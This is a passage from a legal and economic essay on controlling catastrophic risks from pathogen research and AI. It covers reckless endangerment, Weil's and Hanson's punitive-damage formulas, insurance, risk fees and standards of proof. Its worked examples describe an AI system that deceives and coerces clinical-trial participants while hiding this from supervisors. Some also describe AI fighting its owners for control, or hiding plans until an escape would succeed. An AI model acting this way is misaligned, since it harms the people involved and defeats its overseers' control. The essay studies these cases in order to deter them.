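| Risking a catastrophe (Model Penal Code) | A risk of widespread injury or damage | Recklessness | Yes, because the risk must be unjustifiable |
| Postericide (McKinnon) | Conduct fit to bring about near extinction | Intention or recklessness | Left open |
| Ecocide (2021 panel) | An unlawful or wanton act | Knowledge of a substantial likelihood of severe damage | Yes, unless the act is unlawful |
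| Climate homicide (Arkush and Braman) | Deaths | Depends on the type of homicide | Depends on the type of homicide |

### Proving a small risk beyond reasonable doubt

To convict someone of risking a catastrophe, a prosecutor must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the risk was substantial, but not that the catastrophe would probably have happened. The Model Penal Code doesn't specify how probable a harm must be for the risk to count as substantial. Robinson (2003), in *Prohibited Risks and Culpable Disregard or Inattentiveness*, describes a sliding scale in criminal law like the one in *Ethyl*, the leaded petrol case, where a lower probability is enough if the harm is greater. By that standard, a one-in-10,000 chance of killing ten million people could well be substantial, since it amounts to 1,000 expected deaths. The Pier 34 case offers little guidance on how low the probability can be,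 because the engineer thought the collapse was nearly certain.

Disagreement among experts is a greater obstacle to conviction than a low estimate of the risk. Jurors can convict without resolving the disagreement if they consider even the lowest credible estimate substantial. But if a respectable minority of experts thinks there is no risk, jurors may have to acquit. A 60 percent chance that a theory of danger is correct meets the civil standard of proof but falls far short of the criminal standard.

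The prosecutor may instead be able to rely on what the defendant knew. Suppose a laboratory's own safety report says there is a 10 percent chance that a theory is right, and that if it is, the experiment has a 50 percent chance of causing a disaster. Although the theory is probably false, a prosecutor could prove beyond reasonable doubt that the director read the report, accepted it and took what he believed was a 5 percent risk. Convicting him would be fairer than convicting someone who had never heard of the theory, because he knew about the risk.

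This would work only if the offence did not require actual danger. Duff defines endangerment as creating a real risk, whatever the person believes. Robinson criticises the Model Penal Code because it can punish people for disregarding a risk even if they created no prohibited risk. He thinks this conflicts with the approach of most American states, which treat results as important. A court in one of those states might acquit the director if later research showed that the experiment had always been harmless.

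The prosecutor must also prove beyond reasonable doubt that the risk was *unjustifiable*. Robinson gives the example of using dynamite, which might be justified to build a hospital but not to entertain an explosives club. Virus research is closer to the hospital case. Jurors who think it might have led to a valuable vaccine may have a reasonable doubt that the risk was unjustifiable, even when the danger is clear.

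### What the defendant believed

Someone who sincerely believes that an experiment cannot cause a catastrophe is not reckless, even if the belief is foolish. Recklessness is therefore a poor standard for controlling the people who may be most dangerous. A company could benefit from choosing a chief executive who dismisses every warning.

Jurors do not have to accept a defendant's word about what he believed. Arkush and Braman point to reports that oil companies were protecting their own facilities against rising seas and stronger storms while publicly disputing climate science. A director who says that a virus is harmless but sends his family out of town before the experiment will have trouble persuading a jury that he believed it. Someone who avoids a safety study because he suspects it will find a danger is also aware of a risk.

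Legislators could instead punish negligence, which would require only that the defendant *should* have been aware of the danger. Montana already has an offence of negligent endangerment. Duff gives some support to this approach, since failing even to notice a danger can show that a person does not care enough about others. But it could also send people to prison for honest scientific mistakes. Punishing negligence is easier to justify when the defendant ignored an obvious check, such as an independent review, than when he weighed the evidence and got it wrong.

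Suppose the head of an AI company says publicly that AI has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, and continues to develop it. He has admitted that he knows of a risk, and 10 percent is plainly substantial. But his figure probably describes the whole industry, and the crime concerns only the risk he creates. If his company's withdrawal would reduce the danger from 10 percent to 9.8 percent, the company adds 0.2 percentage points, or 16 million expected deaths among the eight billion people alive. That should be enough for a conviction if the risk is unjustified. But if he believes that a more careless rival would take his place and raise the danger to 11 percent, he thinks he is making the world safer. The prosecutor would then have to show either that he did not believe this or that no law-abiding person would have gone ahead on that basis.

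An executive's openness about the risk of catastrophe should be a reason for a lighter sentence, but not a complete defence. The owners of Pier 34 hid the cracks, and the court treated the concealment as part of the crime. But a warning helps people only if they can act on it. Customers who knew about the pier could have stayed at home, but nobody can avoid a catastrophe that kills everyone. Prosecutors should also look for evidence beyond the executive's public estimate of the risk, such as test results that the company ignored, because otherwise executives would stop giving estimates.

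### Fair warning

People should be able to find out what is criminal before they act. Robinson argues that they cannot do so from the Model Penal Code, because it defines a blameworthy state of mind but not which risks are forbidden. An acquittal does not establish which risks are allowed either. Bostian's jury may have decided that he was not to blame, but its verdict does not mean that other train drivers may take a curve at twice the speed limit.

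The difficulty is worse for new technology. Karetny and Asbell argued that any ambiguity in the statute should count in their favour, but the court found the wording clear, since a catastrophe can happen in innumerable ways. That is reasonable for the owners of a collapsing pier, who could tell that it should be closed without reading the statute. But a virologist planning an unprecedented experiment has much less idea of which risks a jury will later consider substantial and unjustifiable.

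Robinson would add a separate rule against creating a substantial and unjustified risk, with an exception for conduct that is common and that the community generally regards as lawful. The exception protects ordinary drivers and builders. It could also protect an industry whose members all take the same reckless risk, a result Judge Hand refused to accept for tugboats without radios.

A detailed rule gives people much better warning than a broad offence does. If a legislature bans a certain experiment outside the highest-containment laboratories, a researcher can easily find out whether her project is legal. Jurors also don't have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. But legislators can write detailed rules only for dangers they have thought of, so a broad offence remains useful for prosecuting someone who ignores a clear and specific warning about a danger that no rule covers.

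### Who in a company is guilty

Karetny and Asbell ran their own business and had heard the warnings themselves. In a large company, the engineer who understands the danger may have no power to stop the project, and the chief executive who could stop it may have seen only a reassuring summary. Neither is clearly guilty of consciously disregarding the risk. The problem is worse for postericide, because international courts try individuals, while McKinnon expects that the perpetrators would mostly be states and companies. She accepts that the law would need principles for assigning a group's conduct to particular people, but does not supply them.

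The Model Penal Code's offence of failing to prevent a catastrophe offers a partial solution. It covers someone who agreed to the act that created the threat and then knowingly or recklessly failed to take reasonable measures against it. An executive who approved a dangerous project could be guilty even if others carried it out. Prosecutors would still have to prove what she knew. Legislators could make that easier by requiring a named executive to read and sign each safety assessment, so that she could not later deny having seen its warnings.

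Prosecutors can also charge the company itself. Public Citizen and Fair and Just Prosecution note that New York courts have convicted corporations of reckless endangerment and often sentenced them to a conditional discharge, which spares the company further punishment if it meets certain conditions. Those conditions could restrict the dangerous activity. Arkush and Braman would go further by using the threat of a homicide conviction to make oil companies restructure as public benefit corporations, which must pursue a public purpose as well as profit. They cite the 2020 settlement with Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid painkiller OxyContin, as a precedent. If a company's work is still dangerous, restrictions or restructuring may be more useful than a fine because they can reduce the remaining risk.

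## Making those who create the risk pay before the catastrophe

Criminal law mostly applies to people who knew they were taking an unjustified risk. A financial charge on the risk itself could also restrain a company that has honestly misjudged the danger, provided the charge is due while the company can still pay.

Ordinary damages are owed only after the harm has happened, which is too late if the harm exceeds what the defendant can pay. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, imagines an AI developer with assets of less than $1 trillion that can release a model cautiously or hastily. A cautious release has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. A hasty release is more profitable but has a 1 percent chance of causing $5 trillion. If the developer has $500 billion, it expects to pay $5 billion in damages either way, although the expected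 harm is $10 billion from the cautious release and $50 billion from the hasty one. Strict liability therefore gives it no financial reason to be cautious.

Some proposals would make a company pay after a near miss. Others would make it pay through insurance or fees, whether or not it has an accident.

### Strict liability, insurance and punitive damages

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil assumes that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. His proposal, summarized in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, combines strict liability for developers with compulsory insurance and a new kind of punitive damages.

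Under strict liability, claimants would not have to prove negligence. Under existing law, someone injured by an AI system would usually have to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented her injury, which is difficult when nobody knows how to make such systems reliably safe. Weil wants courts or legislatures to treat training and deploying unpredictable, uncontrollable systems as abnormally dangerous activities, so that strict liability applies.

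Ramakrishnan would keep negligence as the main rule. A developer that chooses the cautious release might persuade a jury that it was not negligent and so avoid bankruptcy. This gives it a reason to be careful even when it could never pay the full damages. Weil argues that negligence law would require only established safety practices, while strict liability would also reward developers for finding better ones. Compulsory insurance does not fully answer Ramakrishnan's point either. In his example, a $10 billion policy would cost the same for both releases because either catastrophe would exhaust it.

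The amount of insurance would rise with the system's dangerous capabilities. Weil told AXRP that a regulator could set it according to the worst harm the system might do. The developer would then have to find an insurer willing to sell it an affordable policy, or persuade investors to put up the money. Insurers lose money if they underestimate a risk, so they are likely to be more cautious than a developer who dismisses the danger.

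Punitive damages would make companies pay for the risk of losses too large to insure. In Weil's example, a company uses an AI system to run a clinical trial of a risky drug. The system cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. The drug does $100,000 of harm to each of 100 participants, which entitles them to $10 million in compensation in total. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of an uninsurable catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. That is an expected loss of $2 billion, so each participant receives another $20 million in punitive damages.

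The company presumably believed the system was safe, or it would not have used it. If it was wrong about that, it had little reason to be confident that the failure would be mild.

### Weil's formula

Weil calculates each claimant's share of the punitive damages, *S*, as follows:

*S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)*

- *N* is the expected uninsurable harm from the defendant's conduct, meaning the probability of each uninsurable catastrophe multiplied by its cost.
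- *CP* is the claimant's own compensatory damages.
- *CT* is the total expected harm from the conduct that courts could practically compensate.
- *EP* is the elasticity of the uninsurable risk with respect to the claimant's injury. It measures how far precautions against that injury also reduce the risk of catastrophe. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the risk, *EP* is 1. If they cut the risk by only 10 percent, it is 0.2.
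- *EA* is the average elasticity across all the compensable injuries.

Suppose that releasing a system creates a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction. Eight billion lives at $10 million each are worth $80 quadrillion, so *N* is $80 billion. Suppose the system also does $100,000 of compensable harm to each of 2,000 people, or $200 million in total. It deceived half of them, and precautions against deception would reduce the extinction risk in full proportion (*EP* = 1). Ordinary errors that have less to do with extinction harmed the other half (*EP* = 0.2). The average elasticity is 0.6.

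| | Deceived claimant | Claimant harmed by an ordinary error |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all compensable harm (*CP / CT*) | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Relative elasticity (*EP / EA*) | 1.67 | 0.33 |
| Punitive damages (*S*) | $66.7 million | $13.3 million |

The awards to all 2,000 people total $80 billion. Most of this goes to the victims of deception, because the precautions that would have protected them would also have done the most to prevent extinction.

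A jury would have to estimate *N* as a reasonable developer would have done at the time of release. Weil suggests that experts test the system for each route to catastrophe and estimate how likely it is that the system could follow that route, and how likely it would be to do so if it could. Adding up the expected harm across these routes gives only a lower limit, because the testers cannot think of every route.

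How much the company expects to pay depends heavily on the meaning of *CT*. Weil defines it as an expected amount, but he also suggests that a court could use the harm the system has actually done. Suppose the release had only a 10 percent chance of leading to any compensable accident. If the court divides $80 billion among the victims of such an accident, the company's expected payment at release is only $8 billion. To make the company expect to pay $80 billion, the court would have to award $800 billion after the accident.

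Few companies could pay that, so the judgment-proof problem returns. Even $80 billion is eight times the limit that Weil gives for commercial insurance. If the chance of extinction were one in 1,000, *N* would be $80 trillion. Near-miss damages can therefore recover the full amount only for fairly small risks of extinction. For larger risks, the law would have to rely on the insurance requirement, which would amount to a ban if no insurer offered enough cover.

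The calculation also assumes a change in the law on fatal accidents. In almost every American state, relatives can sue for their own losses when someone dies, but nobody can recover the value of the life to the person who died. Weil told AXRP that this rule, taken literally, would set the damages for a quick and painless human extinction at zero. He doubts that a court that accepted the rest of his argument would apply it that literally.

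### Hanson's formula

The economist Robin Hanson had already proposed a simpler formula in *Foom Liability*. "Foom" is a scenario in which an AI system improves itself so quickly that it escapes its owners' control and kills everyone. Hanson was less worried about this than many people, and wanted a policy that would help a great deal if the danger was real and cost little if it was not. He also favoured strict liability and compulsory insurance. Under his formula, the damages, *D*, are

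*D = (M + H) × F^N*

*H* is the harm to the victims. *M* is a fixed sum above zero and *F* is a multiplier above one, both of which lawmakers would choose. *N*, which has nothing to do with the *N* in Weil's formula, is the number of these conditions that contributed to the harm:

1. The system was improving itself.
2. It acted as an agent.
3. It could do a wide range of tasks.
4. It deceived people intentionally.
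5. Its owner monitored it negligently.
6. Its values changed greatly.
7. It fought its owners for control of itself.
8. It stole property from people other than its owner.

Suppose lawmakers set *M* at $1 million and *F* at 3. The system in the clinical trial acted as an agent and deceived people, which meets two of the conditions. If the jury also finds that the company monitored it negligently, three conditions apply and the company owes $11 million × 3³, or $297 million. If the system's wide range of abilities contributed as well, the total is $891 million. If all eight conditions applied, the company would owe about $72 billion.

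| What the court must decide | Weil | Hanson |
|---|---|---|
| About the injury | Its cost and how closely it is connected with the uninsurable risk | Its cost and which of the eight conditions contributed |
| About the catastrophe | Its probability and cost | Nothing |

Hanson wanted to limit the discretion of judges and juries. Weil told AXRP that he doubts the formula would limit their discretion much, because several of the conditions are matters of degree. He also sees no good reason to weigh all eight equally. Another weakness is that the damages grow with the harm done. If the trial had injured ten times as many people, *D* would be about nine times as large, even if the system had come no closer to causing a catastrophe.

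Hanson's formula would still be more predictable. With a multiplier of 3, a dispute over one condition changes the damages threefold, whereas experts could easily disagree about the probability of extinction by a factor of 1,000. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Weil for AXRP, suggested developing a simple checklist whose results approximate those of Weil's formula. Weil agreed that legislators could require juries to use one if someone found a good enough version. That seems the most promising form of the idea, since companies can respond to a charge only if they can roughly predict its size.

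### Objections to charging for near misses

Punitive damages on this scale may be unconstitutional in the United States. Courts normally award them only for malice or recklessness, and due process limits how far they can exceed compensatory damages. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards above a single-digit ratio would be valid. The ratio is 200 to one in the clinical trial and 400 to one in the extinction example. A 1993 case offers Weil some support. The Court upheld an award more than 500 times the compensatory damages, after several justices considered the harm the defendant's scheme could have done.

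Weil thinks a statute would help answer the constitutional objection, part of which is that companies lack warning of what they might have to pay. He does not expect courts to make the change themselves. The economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued decades ago that punitive damages should make up for the cases in which wrongdoers escape payment, and courts did not follow them. Passing a statute would not be easy either, because when legislatures change tort law, they usually make suing harder.

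A more practical worry is that jurors would have to estimate the probability of human extinction. Weil replies that anyone who decides how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe must make such an estimate, at least implicitly. Jurors would make theirs after a system had failed in a particular way, so they would have better evidence than a regulator has before the system is released. He also argues that their estimates need not be accurate as long as they are not biased in one direction.

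That last argument fails if the company cannot pay the larger awards. Suppose the right award is $100 billion, the company has that much, and juries are equally likely to award $20 billion or $180 billion. The awards average $100 billion, but the company expects to pay only $60 billion, because bankruptcy protects it from the excess. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, adds that unpredictable awards might lead companies to spend money on lawyers instead of safety.

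Companies might also prevent the injuries that lead to lawsuits without reducing the risk of extinction. The developer in the clinical trial example could keep its system out of jobs where deception would injure people who could sue. The formula partly addresses this. If a company halves the compensable harm without reducing the extinction risk, *N* stays the same and the remaining victims divide the same punitive damages. But if the company prevents every compensable injury, nobody can sue and it pays nothing.

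Ramakrishnan argues that the prospect of liability also discourages developers from investigating and disclosing dangers, which matters especially in AI because so much of the expertise is inside the companies. A developer that has already caused more harm than it can pay for may take greater risks before the court rules, hoping to earn enough to survive. A huge award for a near miss could have the same effect.

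Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures impose extra damages on developers that failed to look for and disclose harmful incidents, or that did not hire independent investigators. Directors who had not hired independent investigators could be personally liable after a catastrophe. He doubts these measures would be enough, and concludes that the law must also require developers to investigate their risks in advance and let independent parties check that they do.

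Catastrophes that give no warning are the hardest cases for Weil's and Hanson's proposals. Hanson thinks near misses are likely to be much more common than his extreme scenario, because that scenario requires so many specific things to go wrong. In some near misses, the system would try to hide its plans and fail. In others, it would escape but lack the abilities to do much damage. This argument is weaker for a system that can tell when an attempt would fail and waits until it is likely to succeed.

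Weil says the scheme does not need any near misses to happen, as long as developers expect that they would probably have one before a catastrophe. He accepts that it works badly if they have good reason to expect none. Compulsory insurance helps if a developer is wrong to expect no near misses, because the insurer can charge for the risk of them. It does not help if the developer is right, because the insurer would never have to pay for a near miss and could not pay for the catastrophe.

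### Nuclear insurance as a model

An insured company pays premiums every year, whether or not it has an accident. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) describes what insurers look for in a risk, including losses that occur by chance and have a limited maximum. Insurers also need a way to estimate the risk. The risk of an unprecedented catastrophe is hard to estimate, and the losses may have no practical maximum.

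Nuclear power presented the same difficulty in the 1950s. According to Farquhar and colleagues, insurers were unwilling to cover reactors until Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, which limited the operators' liability and made them buy as much insurance as the market offered. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports that under the current version of the Act, private insurers provide about $500 million of cover, the nuclear companies together cover about $13 billion more, and the government takes on the rest. The government has so far made a modest profit, as insurers of rare disasters usually do before a disaster happens.

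Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes a similar regime for AI accidents that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The developer alone would be liable, without proof of fault. The law would cap the damages and require insurance up to the cap.

Bankruptcy already limits how much a company can be made to pay, so a legal cap on liability may weaken the incentive to take care less than it seems to. If a company with $20 billion had to insure itself for $200 billion, its premium would reflect up to ten times as much harm as its own assets could pay for. Trout thinks a cap much above $200 billion would probably not make developers more careful and would only lead them to do less. Doing less may be an advantage if the activity is too dangerous to continue at its present scale.

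Insurers can also act as private inspectors. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool that provides liability cover, sends specialised engineers to inspect plants. A separate insurer owned by the power companies requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which does its own inspections. In one case, after a power company's chief executive and chief operating officer ignored warnings, the institute shared those warnings with the company's board and the federal regulator, which led to both executives being dismissed.

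Insurance can make people less careful, because somebody else will pay for the damage. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, concludes that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect. For frontier AI, Trout recommends compulsory insurance only for catastrophic risks, preferably from one specialised insurer or a mutual that the developers own together. A developer could not meet the requirement with an insurer it owned alone, because it would still bear the risk itself. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though the company did not fund the research.

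Weil rejects the nuclear model for AI because the public bears all losses above the cap. He finds that easier to accept for reactors, which regulators know how to make safe. Farquhar and colleagues identify another weakness. Nuclear companies do not have to set aside their contributions to the shared layer in advance, so the money might not be there when victims need it.

Catastrophe bonds would avoid that problem, because investors put up the money before any disaster. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) describes how they could work for AI. A developer would pay investors perhaps 10 to 14 percent a year on the money they put up, and the investors would lose some or all of that money if a specified disaster happened. Developers with better safety ratings would pay less. If five large developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds would provide $350 million to $500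 million of cover. Even $500 million is only 1/32,000 of a $16 trillion loss. The bonds could put a useful price on particular safety failures, but the annual payments are far too small to reflect the full risk of a catastrophe.

### Making competitors share the bill

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that the rest of the industry pay whatever the responsible company cannot. The idea is based on the state funds that pay policyholders when an insurer fails. Each company's share would depend on how risky it was, which regulators could estimate from its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI.

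Suppose a developer with $200 billion causes $1 trillion of damage. It loses everything, and its competitors must pay the other $800 billion. A competitor with a quarter of their combined risk score owes $200 billion, even though it had nothing to do with the accident.

The threat of having to pay such a bill would give competitors a reason to watch one another and share safety tools. They might also agree on common precautions or outside audits, and Friedman would exempt these agreements from competition law. A company might take more risks if others will pay for them, but it would have to use up its own money first. Friedman adds that when a company can't pay all the damages it owes, its victims already bear the rest. His scheme would shift that loss to competitors, who are in a better position to object.

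Competitors would need to see enough of one another's work to know when to object, and AI companies guard that information closely. The proposed measure of risk has the same fault as a tax on size, because a careful company with a large model could owe more than a reckless one with a smaller model.

The scheme also raises the limit on damages without removing it. In a comment on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil estimates that joint liability would increase the largest harm that courts could compensate by less than a factor of ten. If the whole industry could raise $2 trillion, it could pay for one-eighth of a $16 trillion disaster. It might raise less, because a disaster serious enough to trigger the scheme would probably reduce the value of every AI company, and if the disaster were human extinction, the companies would never pay at all.

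### Charging a fee for the risk

A government can avoid these limits by charging for the risk in advance. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout proposes that developers pay a fee for each large training run and that the state, in return, act as insurer of last resort. The fee would depend on the probability and cost of various disasters. On the same assumptions as before, the fee for a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would be $80 billion, and the developer would owe it even if it never had a near miss.

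The probability would come from a regular survey of experts, including the developers. To encourage honesty, Trout would use a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an estimate and predicts what the others will answer. Experts earn more for answers that are more common than the group predicted. In theory, people earn most by answering honestly if they believe that enough of the others will too. Developers have a reason to understate the danger, so the government could ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee and make sure that most of the experts were independent.

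This method rewards honesty, but if most experts share a mistaken belief, the fee will reflect it. The fee must also distinguish careful developers from careless ones. Trout criticises the nuclear scheme because it based the government's charge on a plant's maximum power output, which gave operators no reason to run the plant more safely. A fee based only on computing power would have the same defect. Weil prefers liability to a tax on AI because two systems of the same size can differ greatly in how dangerous they are, and he doubts that anyone can reliably measure the difference before something goes wrong.

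Trout would spend the revenue on safety research. Developers would choose which projects to support, and the government would add more money to projects with more contributors. A developer that helped make its systems safer could pay lower fees in later years.

Laboratories that work with dangerous pathogens may be easier to charge for risk, because assessors can use records of past accidents and models of how diseases spread. Farquhar and colleagues would add the expected damage to the cost of a research grant. Suppose an experiment needs $2 million and has a one-in-ten-million chance of causing a $16 trillion pandemic. The expected damage is $1.6 million, so the funder should treat it as a $3.6 million project and ask whether the science is worth that much. If $500,000 of safer equipment would cut the risk by three-quarters, it would reduce the expected damage by $1.2 million, and the laboratory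 would have a reason to buy it.

This leaves scientists to judge the benefits of research. Farquhar and colleagues would increase research budgets to cover the charges, so that total funding would not fall but safer projects would become relatively cheaper. *Beyond risk-benefit analysis* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and Snyder-Beattie, 2016), an earlier version of the proposal, suggests paying the charges to the public health and disaster agencies that would have to deal with a pandemic.

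The law could require laboratories to buy liability insurance, or a public body could assess the risk and charge them a fee. An insurer has a financial reason to price the risk correctly, while a public body may come under political pressure. But insurers would need a cap on their liability, and a cap of $10 billion would remove almost all of the charge.

A fee could also cover the risk that terrorists misuse published research. Courts might never hold the scientists liable for that misuse, and insurers would have little reason to charge for it. The study commissioned by the US government found that the risk of deliberate misuse was at least as large as the risk of an accident. For pandemics, a public fee therefore seems better than insurance, even if the estimates behind it are rough.

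Charges on grants would not affect privately funded laboratories, a limit they share with the American ban on federal funding. A legislature could require those laboratories to pay the charge to get a licence. Farquhar and colleagues also suggest that leading journals refuse to publish certain papers without proof of insurance. This would put pressure on university scientists in any country, but not on a company that keeps its results secret.

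## The choice between law that stops too much and law that stops too little

A fee can rise gradually with the estimated risk, but a judge or licensing agency usually has to stop a project or let it go ahead, and either decision can be a mistake. The law stops too much when an agency bans a harmless experiment, a court punishes someone for running one, or researchers abandon one because they fear a lawsuit. It stops too little when a dangerous experiment goes ahead. With the same evidence, an agency can usually make fewer mistakes of one kind only by making more of the other.

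### A hundred projects

Suppose an agency reviews 100 projects, of which 10 are dangerous and 90 are harmless. It cannot be certain which are which, so it scores the evidence against each project and stops every project that scores above some threshold. Dangerous projects tend to score higher. The table compares a low threshold with a high one, using invented figures.

| | Low threshold | High threshold | Stopped only by the low threshold |
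|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous projects stopped (of 10) | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Harmless projects stopped (of 90) | 27 | 2 | 25 |
| Share of stopped projects that are dangerous | 23% | 60% | 17% |

The low threshold stops five more dangerous projects and 25 more harmless ones. It is therefore better if the expected loss from one dangerous project, minus any benefits it would bring, is more than five times the value of one harmless project.

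Each of the 30 projects that only the low threshold stops has a one-in-six chance of being dangerous. If the agency had to show that a project was more likely than not dangerous, it would have to let all 30 go ahead. But if a harmless project is worth *V* and a dangerous one costs *D*, the agency should stop any project whose probability of being dangerous is above

*V / (V + D)*

This comes to 50 percent only if *D* equals *V*. If *D* is five times *V*, it is one in six.

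Catastrophic stakes lower the probability of danger at which the agency should stop a project. Suppose each project would produce knowledge worth $100 million, and a dangerous one also has a one-in-10,000 chance of starting a $16 trillion pandemic. *D* is then $1.5 billion, or 15 times *V*. The agency should stop any project that has more than about a 6 percent chance of being dangerous, and the low threshold leaves society $5 billion better off than the high one. The decision also depends on how likely a dangerous project is to start the pandemic. If that chance were only one in a million, the expected loss would be $16 million, less than the research is worth, and the agency should not stop any of the projects.

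The threshold should be higher when a larger share of projects is harmless. Suppose there are 990 harmless projects for every 10 dangerous ones, and the evidence is as reliable as before. The low threshold now stops 297 harmless projects and the high one stops 22. The low threshold stops five more dangerous projects but also 275 more harmless ones, so it is better only if *D* is more than 55 times *V*. With *D* at 15 times *V*, the high threshold is now better. A screening rule that works well for experiments on pandemic viruses could therefore do a lot of damage if a legislature extended it to all of microbiology.

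Better evidence can reduce both kinds of mistake. In the original example, the agency could use the low threshold to choose projects for closer review instead of banning them. If reviews costing $10 million each cleared 20 of the 27 harmless projects and none of the dangerous ones, the agency would spend $350 million on reviews and save $2 billion worth of research.

### How strong the evidence should be

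Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, asks how strong courts should require evidence to be if the aim is to make people as well off as possible. He finds little justification for the usual civil standard of more than 50 percent, and suspects that people accept it mainly because no other number stands out. Doctors consider how much a treatment would help a sick patient and how much it would hurt a healthy one, so they treat some people who are less than 50 percent likely to be ill.

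Kaplow's analysis of licences and injunctions, which control what people may do in future, has the same structure as the example of the 100 projects. An examiner should demand stronger proof of safe driving from someone who wants to transport hazardous substances than from an ordinary driver.

Damages and punishment mainly affect what people do before anyone goes to court. The expected penalty for an act is the chance that the authorities notice it, times the chance that a court then finds the person liable, times the size of the penalty. A lower standard of proof raises the expected penalty for harmful acts, which deters some of them. It also raises the expected penalty for harmless acts that look similar, so people give up some of those too, an effect Kaplow calls chilling.

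In his example, a lower standard raises the expected penalty from 100 to 110 for a harmful act and from 10 to 12 for a harmless one. The change further deters people who would gain between 100 and 110 from the harmful act. If the act does 300 of harm, society gains about 195 each time someone decides against it. The change also deters people who would gain between 10 and 12 from the harmless act, and society loses about 11 each time. Suppose it prevents 10 harmful acts and 100 harmless ones. Society gains 1,950 and loses 1,100, so the lower standard is better. If it prevented 200 harmless acts instead, society would lose 2,200, and the higher standard would be better.

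The best standard of proof depends partly on how many people are close to changing their minds about whether to act, which is unrelated to whether a particular defendant is more likely than not to have done something harmful. Kaplow concludes that courts should accept weaker evidence when the harm is extreme, liability would readily deter it, and few useful activities would suffer, and should demand very strong evidence when the harm is small and hard to deter and many useful activities are at risk.

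He also shows that the number of mistaken verdicts is a poor measure of how well the law works. If the law deterred every harmful act, the only people left to sue would be innocent, and every finding of liability would be a mistake. A higher standard of proof can even produce more mistaken verdicts, because people who are less afraid of being sued do more of the harmless things that courts confuse with harmful ones. More innocent people then end up in court.

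Kaplow's argument supports a low standard of proof for many catastrophic risks, but it is more convincing for orders that delay a project than for prison sentences. If a court convicted the people behind the 30 extra projects in the table, those behind 25 of the projects would go to prison for harmless research. Kaplow judges legal rules by their effect on welfare and gives no separate weight to the unfairness of such convictions. He does offer another reason for a high standard in criminal cases, the risk that a government might prosecute its political opponents. He also acknowledges that the evidence needed to calculate the best standard for a particular activity is not readily available.

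### Regulation in advance and liability afterwards

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four considerations that determine whether regulation or liability works better:

1. Whether a public authority or the people doing the activity know more about its risks.
2. Whether those people could pay for all the harm they might do.
3. Whether anyone would sue them.
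4. How much each system costs to run.

For catastrophic risks, there are two strong reasons to prefer regulation to liability: those responsible may be unable to pay for the harm, and they may never be sued. Liability can cost less to run, because a regulator has to inspect every laboratory, while a court deals only with those that cause harm. But inspections are cheap compared with a catastrophe. Inspecting 1,000 laboratories at $100,000 each would cost $100 million a year. If that reduced the annual chance of a $16 trillion pandemic by one in 100,000, it would prevent an expected loss of $160 million a year.

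The main argument for liability is that those who create a risk know more about it than regulators do. A laboratory knows which virus it is using and how tired its staff are, and an AI developer knows far more about its model than any official does. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1983) shows that regulation alone does not reduce risk by the right amount because regulators lack knowledge. If a regulator cannot tell laboratories apart, it may require the same filters in all of them. A laboratory with an unusually dangerous virus then needs the threat of liability to make it buy better filters, though that threat is limited by what the laboratory could pay. It is therefore often best to use both regulation and liability.

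### When stricter law increases the danger

A law can burden harmless projects and still fail to stop more dangerous ones. McKinnon accepts that if criminalizing postericide led offenders to conceal dangerous work, that would be a reason to leave the law as it is.

Concealment can reverse the result of the example with 100 projects. Suppose the low threshold leads researchers to stop running tests that might reveal a danger. The agency then stops only four of the ten dangerous projects instead of eight, but still stops 27 harmless ones. Compared with the high threshold, it stops one more dangerous project and 25 more harmless ones, so the low threshold is worthwhile only if *D* is more than 25 times *V*. If *D* is still 15 times *V*, the high threshold is now better. It therefore matters a great deal whether the threat of liability discourages AI developers from investigating and disclosing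 risks, as Ramakrishnan expects.

The threat of a lawsuit can also stop people from reducing a danger. Leach (2022), in *Litigating Catastrophe*, gives the example of prescribed burning, in which foresters light small fires to clear fuel that would feed a large one. When one of these fires escapes, lawsuits against the US government usually fail because the law protects many discretionary decisions by officials, but courts have sometimes ordered the government to pay. Leach argues that this risk of liability gives the Forest Service a reason to wait until a wildfire is already burning before it acts, which leaves more fuel in the forests and leads to larger fires.

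Suppose a controlled burn has a 1 percent chance of escaping and doing $100 million of damage, but reduces the expected damage from future wildfires by $5 million. The burn saves $4 million on average. If the foresters have to pay for escaped fires but gain nothing from the damage they prevent, they expect to lose $1 million and may not light the fire. In theory, a negligence rule avoids this problem because foresters who take proper care owe nothing, but they may still worry that a jury will mistake bad luck for carelessness.

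Leach expects lawsuits to do the most to reduce the risk of a catastrophe if no regulatory scheme already deals with the risk, the defendant is creating the risk rather than trying to reduce it, and the suit targets the underlying cause. The suits that American cities have brought against oil companies over rising seas meet all three conditions. San Francisco and Oakland, for instance, want the companies to pay for sea walls and other defences. Even a suit that fails may keep public attention on a danger for years and push legislators to act.

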